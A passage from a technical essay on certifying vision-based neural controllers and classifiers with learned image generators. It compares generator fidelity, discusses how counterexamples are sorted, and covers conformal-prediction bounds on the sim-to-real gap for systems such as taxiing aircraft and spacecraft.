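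Katz and colleagues compared two small generators this way and published the results as curves. The generator trained to imitate a larger one had higher recall than the one trained directly as a GAN. In their worst misses, the imitating generator drew the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle, and the directly trained generator left out large parts of a centreline dash. Pixel distance doesn't reflect how much such errors matter to the controller, so looking at the worst cases is at least as informative as looking at the curves.

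Their images came from the training data, which makes the generator look more accurate than it is on new images. Akinwande and colleagues used held-out frames for both the taxiing and the emergency-braking problems. The table gives the root-mean-square error per pixel value and the structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

| Problem | Generator | Weights | Error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
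| Taxiing | Original large GAN | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Small network imitating it | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

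Shrinking the taxi generator for the verifier barely reduced its fidelity. The braking GANs are much worse. They get the average brightness of the scene right but lose its structure. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the paper's sample pictures use each GAN's zero code. If the errors were also computed with that code, another code might match the real frame better.

Cai and colleagues left 3,868 of 10,000 starting cells undecided on the grey braking problem. Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000 in 1,043 hours of GPU time, proving 6,536 safe and finding a collision in the other 3,464. The main remaining doubt about those 6,536 proofs is the GAN, whose pictures have a similarity of 0.449 to the simulator's. Akinwande and colleagues say that their own generator also has no formal guarantee relating it to the camera, and that they trained and tested it only on simulated frames.

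A generator also has to be simple enough to verify, which limits how faithful it can be. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) is restricted to grey, low-resolution images and a small latent code. There is probably still room for improvement within such limits, since the world models were smaller and more accurate than the GANs.

Neither recall nor held-out error can reveal a kind of shift that is missing from the whole collection, such as sleet in the CVAE's data or a second runway in the taxi data. A partial test would be to leave out a known kind of shift, such as frost, train on the others and measure the error on frost. A low error would be encouraging, but it wouldn't guarantee a low error on sleet.

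### Sorting counterexamples and reviewing pictures

When a proof fails because the verifier finds a real counterexample, someone can run the generator on the latent code it found and inspect the resulting picture. If the picture shows a plausible foggy sign that is still legible, the classifier is at fault, and the picture is a useful training example. If it shows a sign with a hole through the middle, the generator is at fault. Wu and colleagues suggest that such failures point to regions where the generator needs more training data. If the fog hides the sign completely, the latent radius is too large.

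Katz and colleagues narrowed the taxi generator's latent range because of their first verification results, then checked that the cut had barely changed the recall. That check is important because without it, anyone could get a certificate by shrinking the set of inputs until it contained no counterexamples.

Sorting counterexamples can be partly automated using the similarity Toledo and colleagues measured between a counterexample and its autoencoder reconstruction. Low similarity could also mean a rare but real condition, so a person should still look at the borderline cases.

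People can also review the generated set before verification. If a reviewer looks at 1,000 random samples and finds nothing wrong, with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of the generator's random output is bad. Verification would still have to cover any bad outputs, and review doesn't help with codes that random sampling almost never selects.

Sorting and review only catch images that the generator produces. An image it leaves out never appears as a counterexample or in a sample, and a successful proof gives the reviewer nothing to inspect. These checks therefore can't find the omissions that make a certificate weaker than it seems.

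### Bounding the gap with statistics

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) avoid the generator altogether in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They say it is an open question whether generative models are valid stand-ins for the real environment. Instead, they measure the perception network's error in estimating the system's position and put a statistical bound on it. A verifier then computes where the system can go if the error stays within the bound.

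The bound comes from conformal prediction, which requires no model of the images or the network. Suppose we have 99 measured errors and want a limit that the next error will not exceed with 95% probability. We take the 95th smallest. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. With N errors and a permitted failure rate α, the limit is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

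A moving system makes many estimates, and all of them have to stay within the bound. A simple approach splits a total failure rate of 5% evenly across 90 steps, which allows each step only 0.056% and requires at least 1,799 recorded runs. Geng and colleagues instead divide the possible states into regions and give each region its own bound, because perception is often poor only in certain places.

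They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The perception network had been trained on images with different contrast, and the test images were blurred. The target was for 95% of runs to stay within the bounds, and between 94.7% and 96.1% of 2,000 test runs did, depending on the settings. The best setting gave predicted ranges about 21% narrower in total than those from a method with a separate bound for each time step, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48.

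The guarantee holds under blur because the calibration runs had the same blur, but real deployment conditions don't match the calibration data in this way. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes the problem for networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. Reliable labels exist only for synthetic images, so the errors used for calibration come from those. Real images tend to produce larger errors, which makes the bound too small. The output doesn't reveal this, because the predicted regions still have a plausible size and shape. Calibrating on labelled real images would solve the problem, but none are available in orbit.

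Conformal prediction could also set the radius r of an inflated perturbation set. One would measure the distance from each held-out real image to the learned set, rank these distances, and use the one at the appropriate rank as r. A new real image from the same source would then fall inside the inflated set with the chosen probability. Photographs of the same room are not independent, so the number of independent scenes limits that probability. With the 30 test scenes in Wong and Kolter's lighting data, it can't exceed 30/31, or 96.8%.

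*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) directly bounds the gap between a simulator and the real system. The bound varies with the system's state and control input, and it holds over the entire state space with a stated probability. The failure probabilities for the separate state variables add up, which is manageable for a vehicle with a few variables. For a small image with 3,072 values, keeping the total failure probability to 5% would mean each value could have a failure probability of only 0.0016%.

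*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method whose safety guarantee does not depend on the simulator. Before a new control policy goes into use, Dejavu computes an upper confidence limit on the policy's safety cost from data collected in the real environment. The limit is valid however much data has arrived, so the operator can check it continuously and stop as soon as the policy passes. This is the right way to use an untrustworthy model, because its errors increase the real data and time needed but do not compromise safety. The guarantee is statistical, though, and obtaining it requires operation in the real environment.

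Run-time monitors are another option. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) predicts the chance that an image-controlled system will stay safe over the coming steps, and uses conformal prediction to bound the error in that estimate. A warning from the monitor could trigger a handover to a person in conditions that no certificate covers. The experiments use simulated cars and a simulated balancing pole because real recordings rarely contain safety violations. The monitor is therefore calibrated in simulation, so its error bounds have the same weakness as the spacecraft bounds.

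### Every specification idealises

Defenders of learned specifications can fairly reply that no formal specification matches the world exactly. Proofs about flight-control software assume equations of motion that leave out some of the air's behaviour, and engineers still value such proofs. Toledo and colleagues present their generator as another environment model of this kind. Cai and colleagues point out that no one knows how to model mathematically which images are possible from a given position. The practical alternative to an imperfect learned set is usually a cruder hand-written set or testing alone.

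A norm ball is a cruder model of weather than the learned set. A ball around a CIFAR-10 image needs a Euclidean radius of 11.1 to include a uniform brightening by 0.2, and nobody can certify a useful classifier on a ball that large. The learned set comes within a Euclidean distance of 3.9 of much more complicated changes.

A failed proof is also more useful when a generator produces the perturbations. The counterexample tends to look like something a camera might capture, so developers can judge it and train on it. Akinwande and colleagues cite research in which failures found in a learned world model also occurred in the real system. A generator used to find faults only has to be accurate for the images that reveal them.

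This is a strong defence of the generator as a tool for finding faults and comparing classifiers, but a weaker defence of the certificate. A successful proof yields no counterexamples, and the classifier may still fail on a real image that the generator cannot produce. The generator's set can also be better than a norm ball without being good enough. A norm ball even has one advantage over it, because a norm ball has volume and so can contain a real photograph with slight sensor noise.

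An engineer who writes an environment model by hand can deliberately make it too broad, for example by allowing stronger winds than any on record, so that the proof errs on the safe side. Training a generator doesn't let the engineer choose the direction of its errors in this way. Widening the latent radius adds more of the variation the generator already produces, but may never add the kinds it misses.

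If developers have enough real images to measure the gap, they could test the classifier on those images. That test is better evidence of accuracy in ordinary fog because it doesn't involve a generator. The proof adds something when rare combinations of conditions matter, when an attacker could choose the conditions, or when small errors build up over a long run, as they do for a taxiing aircraft. It helps in those cases only to the extent that the generator models them correctly.

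### The cost of paired data

Most of these checks need real pairs, which are hard to collect outdoors. If a car has moved between the sunny photograph and the snowy one, the measured error includes the change in the car's position.

Simulators easily produce perfectly matched pairs of original and perturbed images, and so does software that adds fog to photographs, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments. A small error on such pairs shows that the generator imitates the simulator or software well, but not how close its output is to real fog. Real pairs are hardest to collect in blizzards, smoke and other dangerous conditions, where a certificate would be most useful.
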